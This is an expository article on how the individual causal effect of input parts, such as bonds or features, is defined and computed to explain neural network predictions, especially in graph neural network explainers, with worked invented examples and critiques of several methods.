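# The individual causal effect of parts of an input on a neural network's prediction

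## Networks, graphs and the vocabulary of causal effects

The individual causal effect of a part of an input on a neural network's prediction is the difference between the network's output when the input contains that part and its output when the part is removed or replaced. The part may be a bond in a molecule, a region of an image or a passage of text. Researchers compute this effect to explain single predictions. For example, if a network labels a molecule as dangerous, the effect of each bond on that label is one way to identify which bonds were responsible. The name and most of the notation come from the statistics of medical and social experiments. Most work that applies them to parts of an input concerns networks that take graphs.

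### Classifiers and graphs

A neural-network classifier sorts inputs into classes through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers that govern those steps are its parameters. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many labelled examples and adjusts the parameters until the outputs mostly match the labels. The parameters don't change after training, so the network is then a fixed function, f, that takes an input and returns a probability for each class. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, which for two classes means the one above 0.5.

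A graph neural network takes a graph as input, meaning a set of nodes and the edges that join them. Molecules fit this form well, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. *Graph Data Modeling* (Barraza-Chavez, Barghout et al., 2025) works through the example of glucose 6-phosphate, a sugar that cells produce when they break down glucose. Without its hydrogens, the molecule has 16 nodes and 16 edges. Each atom becomes a row of six numbers, three for the element and three for the number of attached hydrogens. Each bond becomes a row of three numbers, two for whether it is single or double and one for whether it lies in a ring. A 16-by-16 grid of zeros and ones, the adjacency matrix, records which atoms share a bond. Including the hydrogens as nodes gives a graph with 29 nodes and 29 edges for the same molecule, so what counts as a "part" of the input depends partly on how someone chose to represent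 it.

The network then works in layers, and *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) describes three computations in each. The network first computes a "message" for a pair of nodes from their current numbers and the relation between them. Then, for every node, it pools the messages from that node's neighbours. Finally, it combines the pooled message with the node's own numbers to produce new numbers for that node. After a few layers, the numbers at one atom depend on atoms several bonds away. When the task is to classify the whole graph, a last step merges all the nodes into one list of numbers and converts it into class probabilities. Deleting a single edge removes every message that would have crossed it, so the deletion can affect nodes well beyond the edge's two endpoints.

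A common test case is MUTAG, a collection of molecules that chemists have labelled as mutagenic (liable to cause genetic mutations) or not. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) reports that MUTAG's graphs have an average of about 18 nodes and 20 edges, and the graph network trained in that work classified 95% of the test molecules correctly. That accuracy doesn't show which atoms and bonds the network relied on for any particular molecule.

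### Explaining one prediction

Explaining a prediction here means naming the parts of the input that were responsible for it. GNNExplainer, the method Ying and colleagues introduced, takes a trained network and one of its predictions and returns a small piece of the input graph and a few features of its nodes. In their example, a graph network predicts that one person in an imaginary social network will take up basketball, and the explanation is a cluster of that person's friends who enjoy ball games. For another person the network predicts sailing, and the explanation is a different cluster of friends who like the water.

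The explanatory subgraph is the set of edges that an explainer offers as the reason for a prediction. The target class is the class that the network predicted on the full input, and the subgraph is supposed to account for that prediction. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, aim for explanations that are post-hoc, local and model-agnostic. This means that the explainer treats a trained network as a black box, explains one input at a time, and works with any architecture. Other explainers look for rules that hold for a whole class of inputs, but that is harder, and *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still counts most explainers of graph networks as post-hoc methods for single inputs.

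Explainers differ in how they decide which parts of an input matter. Some use gradients, the rates at which the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Others fit a simpler model to the network's behaviour near the input. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) describes perturbation methods as changing the input graph, running the network again and observing how the output changes, on the principle that the prediction should stay much the same as long as the important features remain. Methods based on the individual causal effect belong to this third group.

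"Responsible" is an imprecise word, though. Ying and colleagues search for a subgraph that makes the prediction as certain as possible when it is the network's only input. In the same passage, they call an edge a good explanation if removing it sharply lowers the probability of the prediction. These tests differ, and the same edges may not pass both. The vocabulary of causal effects is useful mainly because its users must say which two situations they are comparing.

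### Treatment, control and the missing outcome

The vocabulary of causal effects developed around experiments on people, animals and plots of land, and it is easiest to learn from a medical trial. Stef van Buuren's *Need for individual causal effects* starts with John, who has had a stroke and is eligible for a standard surgery or a new one. The new surgery is the treatment and the standard surgery is the control. Each patient has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the number of years the patient would live after the treatment, and Y(0) is the number of years the patient would live after the control. Van Buuren makes up both values for eight patients.

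| Patient | Years after new surgery, Y(1) | Years after standard surgery, Y(0) | Individual causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 14 | 13 | +1 |
| Caren | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Joyce | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Robert | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Ruth | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Nick | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| Peter | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| Torey | 9 | 8 | +1 |
| Average | 5 | 7 | −2 |

The individual causal effect for a patient is that patient's Y(1) − Y(0). The average causal effect is the mean of these differences over the population, here a loss of two years. *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality* (Jiang, Liu and Xiong, 2023) calls these two quantities the individual and average treatment effects. A hospital that had to pick one surgery for everybody should keep the standard one, yet John, Peter and Torey would all live longer with the new one. In a more extreme example from the textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024),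 ten members of a family of twenty would die if all of them had a heart transplant, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. But the transplant changes the outcome for twelve of the twenty, killing six who would otherwise have lived and saving six others.

No real trial could produce a table like van Buuren's. If Joyce has the standard surgery, her doctors learn that she lives another four years, but not that she would have lived only one with the new surgery, because she cannot go back and have that instead. The same is true of every patient, so each row is always missing at least one of its two numbers, and therefore the difference between them. Holland (1986) named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" in *Statistics and Causal Inference*.

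The usual way around this problem is to estimate the average effect instead of the individual one. If chance alone decides who gets which surgery, the patients who receive the new one are a random sample of all the patients, so their mean survival estimates the mean of the whole Y(1) column. The mean survival of the other group estimates the mean of the other column in the same way. The difference between the two means estimates the average causal effect, even though no one has observed an individual effect. Without further assumptions, a randomised trial cannot show which surgery is better for John. Holland warns that where effects vary a lot between individuals, the average may be irrelevant to the one person of interest, however carefully it is estimated.

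The problem is more severe in some cases than in others. Holland contrasts a fourth-grader, who can spend the year on a new arithmetic programme or the standard one but not both, with a light switch. Most people would say they know what the light does with the switch on and with it off, since they can try one and then the other. Holland points out that they are assuming that the response to each position does not depend on when they try it, and that the first trial does not affect the second. Neither assumption is plausible for a pupil. A trained network is much more like the switch, since anyone who has it can run it on both inputs.

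Holland also stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. Hernán and Robins point out that "the causal effect of aspirin" is meaningless until somebody specifies the dose, how and for how long the patient takes it, and what the alternative is. A treatment can also come in several versions. If a patient would survive a transplant by one surgeon but die after the same operation by another, "the effect of a transplant" on that patient has no single value. It is at least as easy to be vague about what it means for part of a graph or an image to be "absent".

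### Structural causal models and the do-operator

Potential outcomes say what to compare. They do not say where the outcomes come from, and for that many authors turn to the structural causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model is a set of functions, one for each variable, and each function computes the variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors that the model leaves unexplained. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives a small example with three variables:

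z = f_Z(u_Z)
x = f_X(z, u_X)
y = f_Y(x, u_Y)

In the trial, Z is the hospital to which the ambulance brings the patient, X is the surgery and Y is the number of years the patient survives. The u's are all the other factors that affect each variable. The hospital influences which surgery the patient gets, and the surgery influences survival. Since z does not appear in the third equation, in this model the hospital influences survival only through the choice of surgery.

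The do-operator represents an intervention from outside. Writing do(X = x₀) means replacing the equation for X with the constant x₀ and leaving every other equation alone. The patient now gets surgery x₀ whatever the hospital's habits are, while survival still follows from the surgery by the same function f_Y. A particular patient corresponds to particular values u of the background factors, and Pearl writes Y_x(u) for the potential outcome, which is the outcome the altered model gives for that patient. The individual causal effect is Y_1(u) − Y_0(u), the difference between the outcomes under do(X = 1) and do(X = 0) with u held the same. Averaging over patients gives E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)], where E stands for the mean.

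The do-operator expresses something that ordinary conditional averages do not, as van Buuren's table shows. Suppose a doctor with perfect foresight gives each patient whichever surgery is better for that patient. John, Peter and Torey get the new one and live 14, 10 and 9 years, a mean of 11. The other five get the standard one and live 5.4 years on average. Comparing the two groups suggests that the new surgery adds 5.6 years. This is the difference between E[Y | X = 1] and E[Y | X = 0], the averages among the patients who received each surgery. The do-operator gives the averages that would result if everyone received the same surgery. In the table, these are 5 years for the new surgery and 7 for the standard one, a loss of two years. In Pearl's three-equation model the two kinds of average coincide, but only because Pearl assumes that the background factors are independent of one another.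 The doctor's foresight breaks that assumption, because the prospects that determine how long a patient lives now also determine the choice of surgery.

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, treat a neural network itself as a structural causal model, with its neurons as the variables and the computations in its layers as the functions. The language of trials can then be applied to networks, with the input corresponding to the surgery and the output to the years of survival.

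### A molecule with three parts

In an invented example, a molecule has two nitro groups, A and B, and a carbon bond, C. A nitro group is a nitrogen atom with two oxygens, and nitro groups on carbon rings are a known source of mutagenicity. The explainer in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) picked out both nitro groups in one mutagenic compound. Each group contains several bonds but counts here as one part. Suppose a trained network predicts the probability of the class "mutagenic" for every combination of the three parts. The probabilities are made up, and the label flips at 0.5.

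| Parts in the graph | Probability of "mutagenic" | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| none (empty graph) | 0.30 | not mutagenic |
| A | 0.85 | mutagenic |
| B | 0.85 | mutagenic |
| C | 0.32 | not mutagenic |
| A and B | 0.95 | mutagenic |
| A and C | 0.86 | mutagenic |
| B and C | 0.86 | mutagenic |
| A, B and C | 0.96 | mutagenic |

The last row is the full molecule, so the target class is "mutagenic". The first row is not 0.5 because real networks often favor one class even when the input gives no evidence for either. For example, *GNNInterpreter* reports that its MUTAG classifier gave "mutagenic" an average probability of about 0.07 on 1,000 random graphs.

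The rest of the pattern is also plausible. For one real molecule, Wang, Wu and colleagues report that a graph network gave a probability of 0.72 when its input was a single nitrogen–oxygen bond from a nitro group, and 0.95 when it was two such bonds. A nitrogen–carbon bond alone gave 0.31, and adding a carbon–carbon bond raised that only to 0.35.

The invented table lists all eight combinations of the three parts. A molecule with twenty bonds, about the average in MUTAG, has 2²⁰ subsets of bonds, more than a million, so an explainer can compare only a few of them.

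## Intervening on a network's input

The do-operator requires a structural causal model. A trained network already has the right form, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues show in a short proof. They only have to add background factors that set the values of the input neurons, since no earlier neurons do. Here, those factors are whatever led someone to choose this molecule as the input.

### From an intervention to a run of the network

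For a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron, the equations are:

x₁ = g₁(u₁)
x₂ = g₂(u₂)
h = f_H(x₁, x₂)
y = f_Y(h)

The first two equations specify one input, just as the background factors u specified one patient in the trial. The last two describe the network. The hidden neuron isn't needed if the question concerns only the inputs and output, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues eliminate it by substitution. Putting the formula for h into the last equation gives y = f_Y(f_H(x₁, x₂)), which is the whole network written as one function, y = f(x₁, x₂). In a deeper network, they substitute one layer at a time, working backwards from the output.

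The intervention do(x₁ = α) replaces the equation for x₁ with the constant α. The second input keeps the value it had, so the output is f(α, x₂). One computes this by overwriting the first input with α and running the network. If the intervention sets both inputs, the output no longer depends on the background factors, so computing the output under do(input = x) is the same as running the network on x.

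Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the individual causal effect of do(x₁ = α) as the network's output with x₁ set to α minus its output on the unaltered input. In the invented molecule, setting nitro group A to "absent" while B and C stay in place lowers the probability of "mutagenic" from 0.96 to 0.86, so the effect is −0.10.

The least obvious step is leaving x₂ unchanged when we intervene on x₁. In Pearl's three-equation example, an intervention on the hospital would also change the surgery. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that a network's inputs may share causes but don't cause one another. For example, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours because the same object produced them, but painting over one patch of a picture doesn't change the pixels around it. Under this assumption, the researchers prove that intervening on one input leaves the probability distribution of all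 the others unchanged. Any path between x₁ and x₂ goes through a shared cause or the output. The intervention cuts the link between x₁ and the shared cause, and two inputs don't influence each other just because they influence the same output.

The assumption fails for some recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry numbers forward from each step to the next. If such a network's output at one step becomes its input at the next, changing an early input also changes the later ones. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a network like this on flight recordings published by NASA. To intervene on a reading, they set its value and then let the network generate the rest of the flight, so that the later inputs could change too. For one test flight that had landed on a slippery runway, they found that the plane's sideways acceleration a minute after touchdown showed strong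 average effects from readings up to seven seconds earlier. Overwriting one number in the recording and keeping all the later numbers would instead have measured that reading's effect with the later inputs held fixed. This problem doesn't arise for a network that classifies a whole molecule in one pass, because its output is never fed back as input.

In a graph, "removing an edge" can mean two different interventions. Deleting the edge from the input changes the adjacency matrix and everything the network computes from it, such as the number of neighbours a node has. Blocking only the message that would cross the edge leaves the input graph unchanged and intervenes on an internal variable. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) treats these interventions as answering different questions about the same fixed network and prefers neither in general. In a molecular graph, the choice depends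 on whether someone wants to know the effect of a bond's presence or of the information passed along it.

### True features and the values plugged in

The assumption that inputs don't cause one another can hold even when the features they describe do, as in many kinds of data. For example, a bank may feed a network both an applicant's income and the applicant's savings, which depend partly on income. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the true features of an object, such as what the applicant really earns, from the inputs, which are the values somebody enters into the program. The two normally match, but they don't have to. Typing a higher income into the form changes neither the applicant's real finances nor the number in the savings field.

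An intervention on the network's input cuts the link between the true feature and the value plugged in. For example, changing a value on an applicant's form doesn't change the applicant. So Janzing and colleagues need to know only that the inputs cause the output, regardless of how the true features influence one another. They add that Y is the program's output and "not a property of the external world".

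The individual causal effect keeps all the other inputs at their actual values. Janzing and colleagues are after something slightly different. They want to explain why the output for one input departs from the average output, so they fix some inputs and average over the rest. If T is the set of fixed inputs and R the set of remaining ones, the interventional expectation is:

E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_R)]

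The interventional expectation draws the remaining inputs from their usual joint distribution, whatever the values in x_T. The conditional expectation, E[f(x_T, X_R) | X_T = x_T], draws them only from cases where the fixed inputs had the values x_T. The theory behind SHAP, a popular software package for attributing predictions to features, used the conditional expectation, but the package computed the interventional one, which was easier and was presented as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional expectation was the right quantity all along and that attempts to "improve" the approximation were a mistake.

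Their main example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which does not depend on x₂. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two features are always equal in the data. Suppose we want to explain the prediction for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1.

| Inputs held fixed | Conditional average of the output | Interventional average of the output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
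| x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in the third row. Learning that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is 1 too, so the conditional average rises from 0.5 to 1, but setting x₂ to 1 gives no information about x₁, so the interventional average stays at 0.5. Janzing and colleagues then compute each feature's Shapley value, which is the average of what the feature adds across all the orders in which the features could be introduced. With conditional averages, x₂ adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25, the same as that of x₁. With interventional averages, x₁ gets the whole 0.5 and x₂ gets zero. The individual causal effect of x₂ is also zero, because changing x₂ from 1 to 0 leaves the output at 1, while changing x₁ from 1 to 0 lowers the output to 0.

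The same example also illustrates a serious argument for conditional averaging. Finding the effect of x₁ requires running the function on x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, a combination that never occurs in the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland defended the conditional version for risk management, objecting that the interventional version evaluates the model at points that never occur in real data and can therefore give highly correlated features implausibly large attributions. A formula is well behaved everywhere, but a trained network's output on an impossible combination may mean very little. This objection applies equally to the individual causal effect.

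Janzing and colleagues reply that conditional averaging can give credit to a feature, such as x₂, that the program never reads. This objection seems decisive for somebody trying to find out what the program does, since deleting x₂ from the program would not change any output.

For other purposes, the other average may be better. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) works through two applications with real data and concludes that neither average is right in general. A bank that wants to debug its network should want the attributions to be true to the model. A biologist who uses a network only to find out which measurements carry information about a disease may want them to be true to the data, and in the data x₂ is as informative as x₁.

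Janzing and colleagues also ran tests on linear functions, where they could calculate each feature's contribution by hand as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. In 1,000 runs with simulated data and another 1,000 with smartphone recordings of human activity, the interventional version came closer to these contributions. But for a linear function, the interventional calculation gives the same result as the hand calculation, so the tests confirm the algebra but can't show which question is better to ask.

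### Whether the do-operator adds anything

For a neural network f, do(input = x) just means running the network on x. The individual causal effect is f(treated input) − f(control input), which a programmer could compute without having heard of causal models. In medicine, Pearl's theory of the do-operator is useful because researchers can use it to work out what an intervention would do from data in which nobody intervened. Anyone with access to a network can intervene directly, so computing the effect doesn't require this theory.

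The notation makes the question precise. In Janzing and colleagues' example, someone who only observed the function's inputs and outputs would see that the output is 1 whenever x₂ is 1, and could easily report x₂ as important. "The output given x₂ = 1" and "the output under do(x₂ = 1)" are different quantities, and ordinary talk of a feature's importance doesn't distinguish them. Anyone using the notation must also state what they hold fixed.

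Some difficulties of estimating causal effects in medicine disappear when the subject is a neural network. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (Khademi and Honavar, 2020) starts with the outcome that can't be observed for a surgery patient. It then treats a network's inputs like treatments in a medical database and estimates their average effects with statistical weighting methods. These methods require several assumptions, including that no unobserved factor influences both treatment and outcome, which Khademi and Honavar call untestable from observational data alone. But they also assume that the user can probe the model with any input. Such a user can run the model on the treated and control versions of an input and subtract one prediction from the other, without weighting or untestable assumptions. Weighting makes more sense for someone who has only a log of past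 predictions.

In a more recent and opposite complaint, Yu, Chen and colleagues argue in *CastX* that causal explainers of graph networks rely mainly on interventions on individual graphs and lack rigorous statistical tests of causality. This objection seems misplaced for a single prediction. If a fixed network always returns the same output for the same input, there is no sampling error for a significance test to measure, and running the network on the original and altered inputs gives the effect exactly. The objection is stronger against claims about many graphs, such as "this network relies on nitro groups", because one molecule is weak evidence for a general rule.

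### Effects on the prediction and effects in the world

*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ice cream sales and drownings. Both rise in hot weather, so a model fitted to the data will predict more drownings when somebody raises the ice cream sales figure in its input. This is a real effect on the prediction, even though selling less ice cream would not prevent drownings.

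Explanations of predictions make it easy to confuse what causes a model's output with what causes the real outcome. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) contrasts causal inference, which estimates effects on real outcomes, with explanations of a model's predicted outcome, and warns that such explanations can lead to recommendations that achieve nothing. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists the mistake as a separate category, in which someone correctly identifies what causes the model's output but wrongly implies that the same causation holds in the world.

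A model can predict accurately from features that do not cause the outcome. A mutation may cause a disease, a symptom may result from the disease, and a third feature may share a cause with it. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a model can use all three kinds of association equally well, so neither the model nor an attribution method applied to it afterwards can distinguish them.

Cheng and colleagues ask when a feature's effect on a model's prediction corresponds to its effect on the real outcome. For a feature with the values 0 and 1, their "model intervention effect" is the predicted probability with the feature set to 1 minus the probability with it set to 0, while the other features keep their values. This is an individual causal effect. They average it over a dataset and look for conditions under which a non-zero average indicates that the feature directly causes the real outcome.

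Two assumptions apply throughout. The first is faithfulness, which means that the data come from a causal graph without loops and that variables are independent in the data exactly when the structure of the graph implies it. This excludes cases where effects cancel exactly, such as heart transplants whose harms and benefits balance so that transplants and deaths show no association. The second is that the model exactly reproduces the true probability of the outcome given the features.

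Suppose also that no variable is hidden and that no feature is a consequence of the outcome. Cheng and colleagues' first theorem is that, under these assumptions, a feature has a non-zero average effect if and only if it is a direct cause of the outcome. In the ice cream case, suppose the number of people at the beach is one of the features and is the direct cause of drownings. Ice cream sales then add no further information about drownings, so changing them does not change a perfect model's prediction.

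The result is weaker if the number of people at the beach is hidden. Cheng and colleagues call an observed cause of a hidden direct cause an "activator" and an observed consequence of it a "proxy". They prove in their second theorem that direct causes, activators and proxies all have non-zero average effects, provided that every hidden direct cause has at least one activator or proxy. They regard both as suitable substitutes for the hidden cause. Ice cream sales are a proxy, because people at the beach buy ice cream, so a non-zero effect for ice cream sales counts as a success under this theorem, even though the paper opens with that feature as a warning.

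The third theorem describes features that have a non-zero effect but aren't substitutes. Suppose the stalls sometimes cut their prices. High sales at full price suggest a more crowded beach than high sales at half price, so a good model will use the price, and changing the price will change the predicted number of drownings. The fourth theorem offers a partial remedy. Across all days, price cuts are independent of drownings, so a test of independence would reveal the error. The test misses some false positives, which arise along certain chains of hidden common causes. Cheng and colleagues advise against any causal reading if a hidden direct cause has neither an activator nor a proxy.

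Cheng and colleagues checked the theorems on data from random causal graphs with 40 to 80 variables, using logistic regression and random forests as the models. When no variables were hidden, the features with non-zero effects agreed almost 100% with the true direct causes. With two to six hidden variables that had substitutes, agreement ranged from about 84% to 99%. With six hidden causes that had no substitutes, it fell to between 69% and 74%, and the models' accuracy fell to between 63% and 68%. The printed formula for agreement can never give less than 100%, so it can't have produced these figures. One table labels the measure a recall rate, so it is probably the share of true causes that the method found. That share would not count false positives, which are the main danger in the ice cream case.

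The semi-synthetic tests are more informative because they show rankings. They use data from an established simulation of car insurance, where the direct causes of a claim's cost for the insured car are the damage to it, its value and theft. Logistic regression and a random forest both predicted the cost with 98.6% accuracy. For logistic regression, the six features with the largest average effects all described direct causes. For the random forest, two features describing the accident's severity ranked fourth and fifth, although severity is not a direct cause. On a second simulation, about water, the method found fewer direct causes, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models' lower accuracy may be the reason.

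The insurance result supports a modest use of these effects, which is choosing between equally accurate models that depend on different features. An expert who already knows the causes can prefer the model that depends on them. Inferring unknown causes in the world from a model's effects requires a nearly perfect model and considerable knowledge of what the data lack. *FADO* (2026) is more cautious. For data in tables, it separately estimates the effect of intervening on each feature in the world and compares that with the feature's importance to a predictor. Where the two disagree, the predictor may be relying on an association that isn't causal.

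### Explainers that look for the causes of the label

The same distinction helps with a dispute about graph explainers. Behnam and Wang (2024) argue in *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models* that nearly all earlier explainers find associations, and that even those motivated by causality "are not causal explanations in essence". They include the Reinforced Causal Explainer of Wang, Wu and colleagues in this criticism. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) describes that explainer as adding edges one at a time and rewarding each according to its causal effect on the network's prediction.

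Behnam and Wang illustrate the problem using graphs whose label depends on a small house-shaped pattern. If the house is usually attached to a tree-shaped base, a network may learn to recognise the tree instead, because that is easier. Behnam and Wang want an explainer to return the house, since the house determines the label. But if the network learned to recognise the tree, then the tree caused its prediction, and an explanation that names the house would be false. Intervening on the input would reveal this, because removing the tree would change the output and removing the house would not.

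Behnam and Wang's method, CXGNN, builds a separate causal model around each node of the graph. The model's variables are the labels of the node and its neighbours, and random numbers that represent unknown influences from nodes and edges. A small neural network learns to predict the central node's label from the random numbers. CXGNN then scores each node by its expected label under its trained model, and returns the highest-scoring node's neighbourhood.

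The equations that define and train these causal models don't include the output of the network CXGNN is supposed to explain, so CXGNN's scores are not evidence about what that network responds to. In the synthetic tests, a node's label is 1 if the node belongs to the correct pattern and 0 otherwise, so the training data already contain the answer. CXGNN matched the correct pattern exactly in 44% to 100% of the graphs, depending on the dataset. The Reinforced Causal Explainer recovered every node of the pattern in five of the six datasets, but in three of those five it never matched the pattern exactly, because it returned extra nodes. For two sets of real molecules, Behnam and Wang report matches of 67% and 75%, but these count any subgraph that lies inside the correct answer and covers at least 60% of it.

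Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) are clearer about the choice in *CIDER*. They distinguish the part of a graph that causally affects its label from the part that produces a trained network's output, and say they focus on the first. CIDER learns to divide a graph into a "causal" and a "spurious" subgraph. It repeatedly replaces the spurious part with newly sampled edges and adjusts the division so that the result stays close to the original graph's. Over several rounds, it removes more of the edges that seem not to matter.

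Zhang and colleagues tested how well the remaining subgraph predicts the true label. On MUTAG, accuracy was 64% to 67%, compared with 57% to 65% for the best competing method at each level of sparsity. On NCI1, another set of molecules, it was 68% to 69%, compared with 54% to 56%. They also applied CIDER to gene activity in blood samples from people with COVID-19, people with influenza and healthy people. It reduced a network of 498 links between genes to 30 links, while classification accuracy fell only from 0.85 to 0.82.

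This shows that a few links carry most of the information about the label, but not that they cause it. Resampling edges in a computer intervenes on a model's input without altering any gene or molecule. The COVID-19 application is especially doubtful because the infection probably changed the gene activity, rather than the reverse. Cheng and colleagues' theorems exclude consequences of the outcome for this reason. Zhang and colleagues also claim that CIDER reduces the influence of unobserved confounders, but they leave the full evaluation of that claim to further experiments.

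Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that the usual scores often fail to show whether an explanation has found the true causal variables. They train new networks on the explanatory subgraphs alone, check whether the predictions remain accurate on data from a different distribution, and use the result to rank explainers across 11,200 combinations of models. This test rewards explainers for finding stable patterns in the data, so it would penalise an accurate account of a network that relies on an unstable pattern, such as the tree in Behnam and Wang's example.

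Other recent papers instead limit their use of causal language. *RACE* (2026), which introduces another explainer of graph networks, keeps it for synthetic data with an explicit generating mechanism. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* similarly warns that a large response to deleted edges shows how sensitive the output is to that intervention, but does not by itself establish a causal effect in the process that generated the data. This restraint is sensible for claims about molecules or patients, but stricter than necessary for claims about a prediction, because the network itself is the mechanism that generates the prediction.

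## The individual causal effect and its relatives

The effect of nitro group A on a fixed network's prediction depends on which two runs of the network we compare. Researchers have used "individual causal effect" for at least three different comparisons. On the invented molecule, A looks decisive under one of them and minor under the other two.

### Inserting a part and deleting it

The definition from Chattopadhyay and colleagues subtracts the output on the actual input u from the output on the altered input, which gave −0.10 for removing A. Deletions are easier to read with the subtraction reversed, so the deletion effect of a part is the output on the full input minus the output after removing the part. For A, it is 0.10.

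Wang and colleagues start from nothing instead. They intervene on the whole graph at once and compare a run on a subgraph alone with a run on an empty graph:

effect of a subgraph = Y(do(subgraph)) − Y(do(empty graph))

This is the insertion effect, and for A it is 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55. (Wang and colleagues then switch to a version based on log-probabilities, so that the score refers to the target class.)

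The third version comes from Lin, Lan and Li (2021), in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, which introduces an explainer called Gem. They delete one edge from the full graph, as in a deletion effect, but they measure the change in the network's loss rather than in its output. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and it compares the output with the true label y:

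effect of edge e = loss(y, f(G without e)) − loss(y, f(G))

The usual loss for a classifier is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the true label. If the molecule is mutagenic, deleting A raises the loss from 0.04 to 0.15.

| Part | Insertion effect | Deletion effect | Rise in loss after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
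| A and B together | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.10 |
| A, B and C together | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

A's insertion and deletion effects differ because adding A raises the output by about 0.55 when B is missing but by only 0.10 when B is present. For A and B together, the two effects are nearly equal because the molecule has no third nitro group that could raise the output in their place. The effects of single parts also don't add up to the joint effect. The deletion effects of A and B sum to 0.20, far below 0.64, while their insertion effects sum to 1.10, although a probability can rise by at most 1.

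Chattopadhyay and colleagues' formula gives the insertion effect if u is the empty graph and the intervention sets A to "present". So the disagreement is about the starting point. A part's insertion effect plus the deletion effect of everything else equals the difference between the predictions for the full graph and the empty one. Here, inserting A raises the prediction by 0.55, deleting B and C together lowers it by 0.11, and the sum is 0.66.

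Which effect to use depends on the purpose. A chemist looking for a change that would stop the network from classifying this molecule as mutagenic needs deletion effects for groups of parts, because removing A or B alone still leaves a probability of 0.86. Someone looking for the smallest piece of the molecule that would produce the prediction by itself needs insertion effects.

Gem's version usually ranks single parts in the same order as the deletion effect, but only when the network is right. Suppose the molecule is harmless and the network has made a mistake. Deleting A now changes the loss by −1.25 and deleting C changes it by −0.22, so C gets the highest score of the three, even though the nitro groups produced the wrong answer. The loss is useful for finding the edges that help the network to be correct, but it fails to explain wrong predictions, which are often the ones people most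 want to understand.

### How Gem turns deletions into a fast explainer

Deleting every edge of every new graph takes many runs, so Lin and colleagues do it only for the graphs in a training set. They then train a second network to imitate the results. They call the first stage distillation, and for each graph it works as follows:

1. Delete each edge in turn from the full graph, record the change in loss, and sort the edges from the smallest rise to the largest.
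2. Go through the sorted list, deleting each edge from whatever remains of the graph. If the loss does not rise, the edge stays out. If it rises, put the edge back and give it a weight based on the size of the rise.
3. Delete the edges with the smallest weights until about K edges are left.

For molecules, Lin and colleagues also keep only the largest connected piece after each deletion, because chemists expect an explanation to be a connected group of atoms. (The printed pseudocode gives the weights the wrong sign, so that a literal reader would delete the most important edges first. This is presumably a misprint.)

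In the invented molecule, every deletion raises the loss a little, so the second step keeps all three parts, and with K = 2 the third step drops C and keeps both nitro groups. This result is sensible even though the deletion effects are small, because only their order matters. Checking one edge at a time also protects against exact duplicates, since deleting the first of two reveals the other's effect. But if the true label is "not mutagenic", the second step deletes A, then B and then C, and nothing remains to explain the mistake. This would affect a fair number of graphs, since the networks that Lin and colleagues explained had accuracies of 88.5% on Mutag, a set of 4,337 molecules, and 78.6% on NCI1. Using the predicted label instead of the true one would avoid the problem.

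The second network reads a graph and outputs a number for each pair of nodes, and training pushes these numbers towards the distilled weights. It needs no access to the inner workings of the network it explains, and it needs only one run for a new graph. On two synthetic datasets, an explanation took 0.5 milliseconds. GNNExplainer, which starts afresh for each graph, took 205 to 265 milliseconds. PGExplainer, which also trains a network to choose edges but relies on the explained network's internal numbers for each node, took about 6.6 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues report a speedup of up to 110 times, but by these figures the second network was more than 400 times faster than GNNExplainer and about 13 times faster than PGExplainer.

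They measured accuracy by running the original network on the explanatory subgraph alone and checking the prediction. So they trained Gem on deletions and tested it on something close to an insertion. The first synthetic dataset, BA-shapes, has house-shaped patterns attached to a random graph, and the network must predict a node's position in a house. The second, Tree-cycles, has rings attached to a tree.

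| Dataset and number of edges kept | Gem | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-shapes, 5 | 93.4% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| BA-shapes, 9 | 99.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Tree-cycles, 6 | 86.1% | 14.3% | 94.4% |
| Tree-cycles, 10 | 95.4% | 96.1% | 89.4% |
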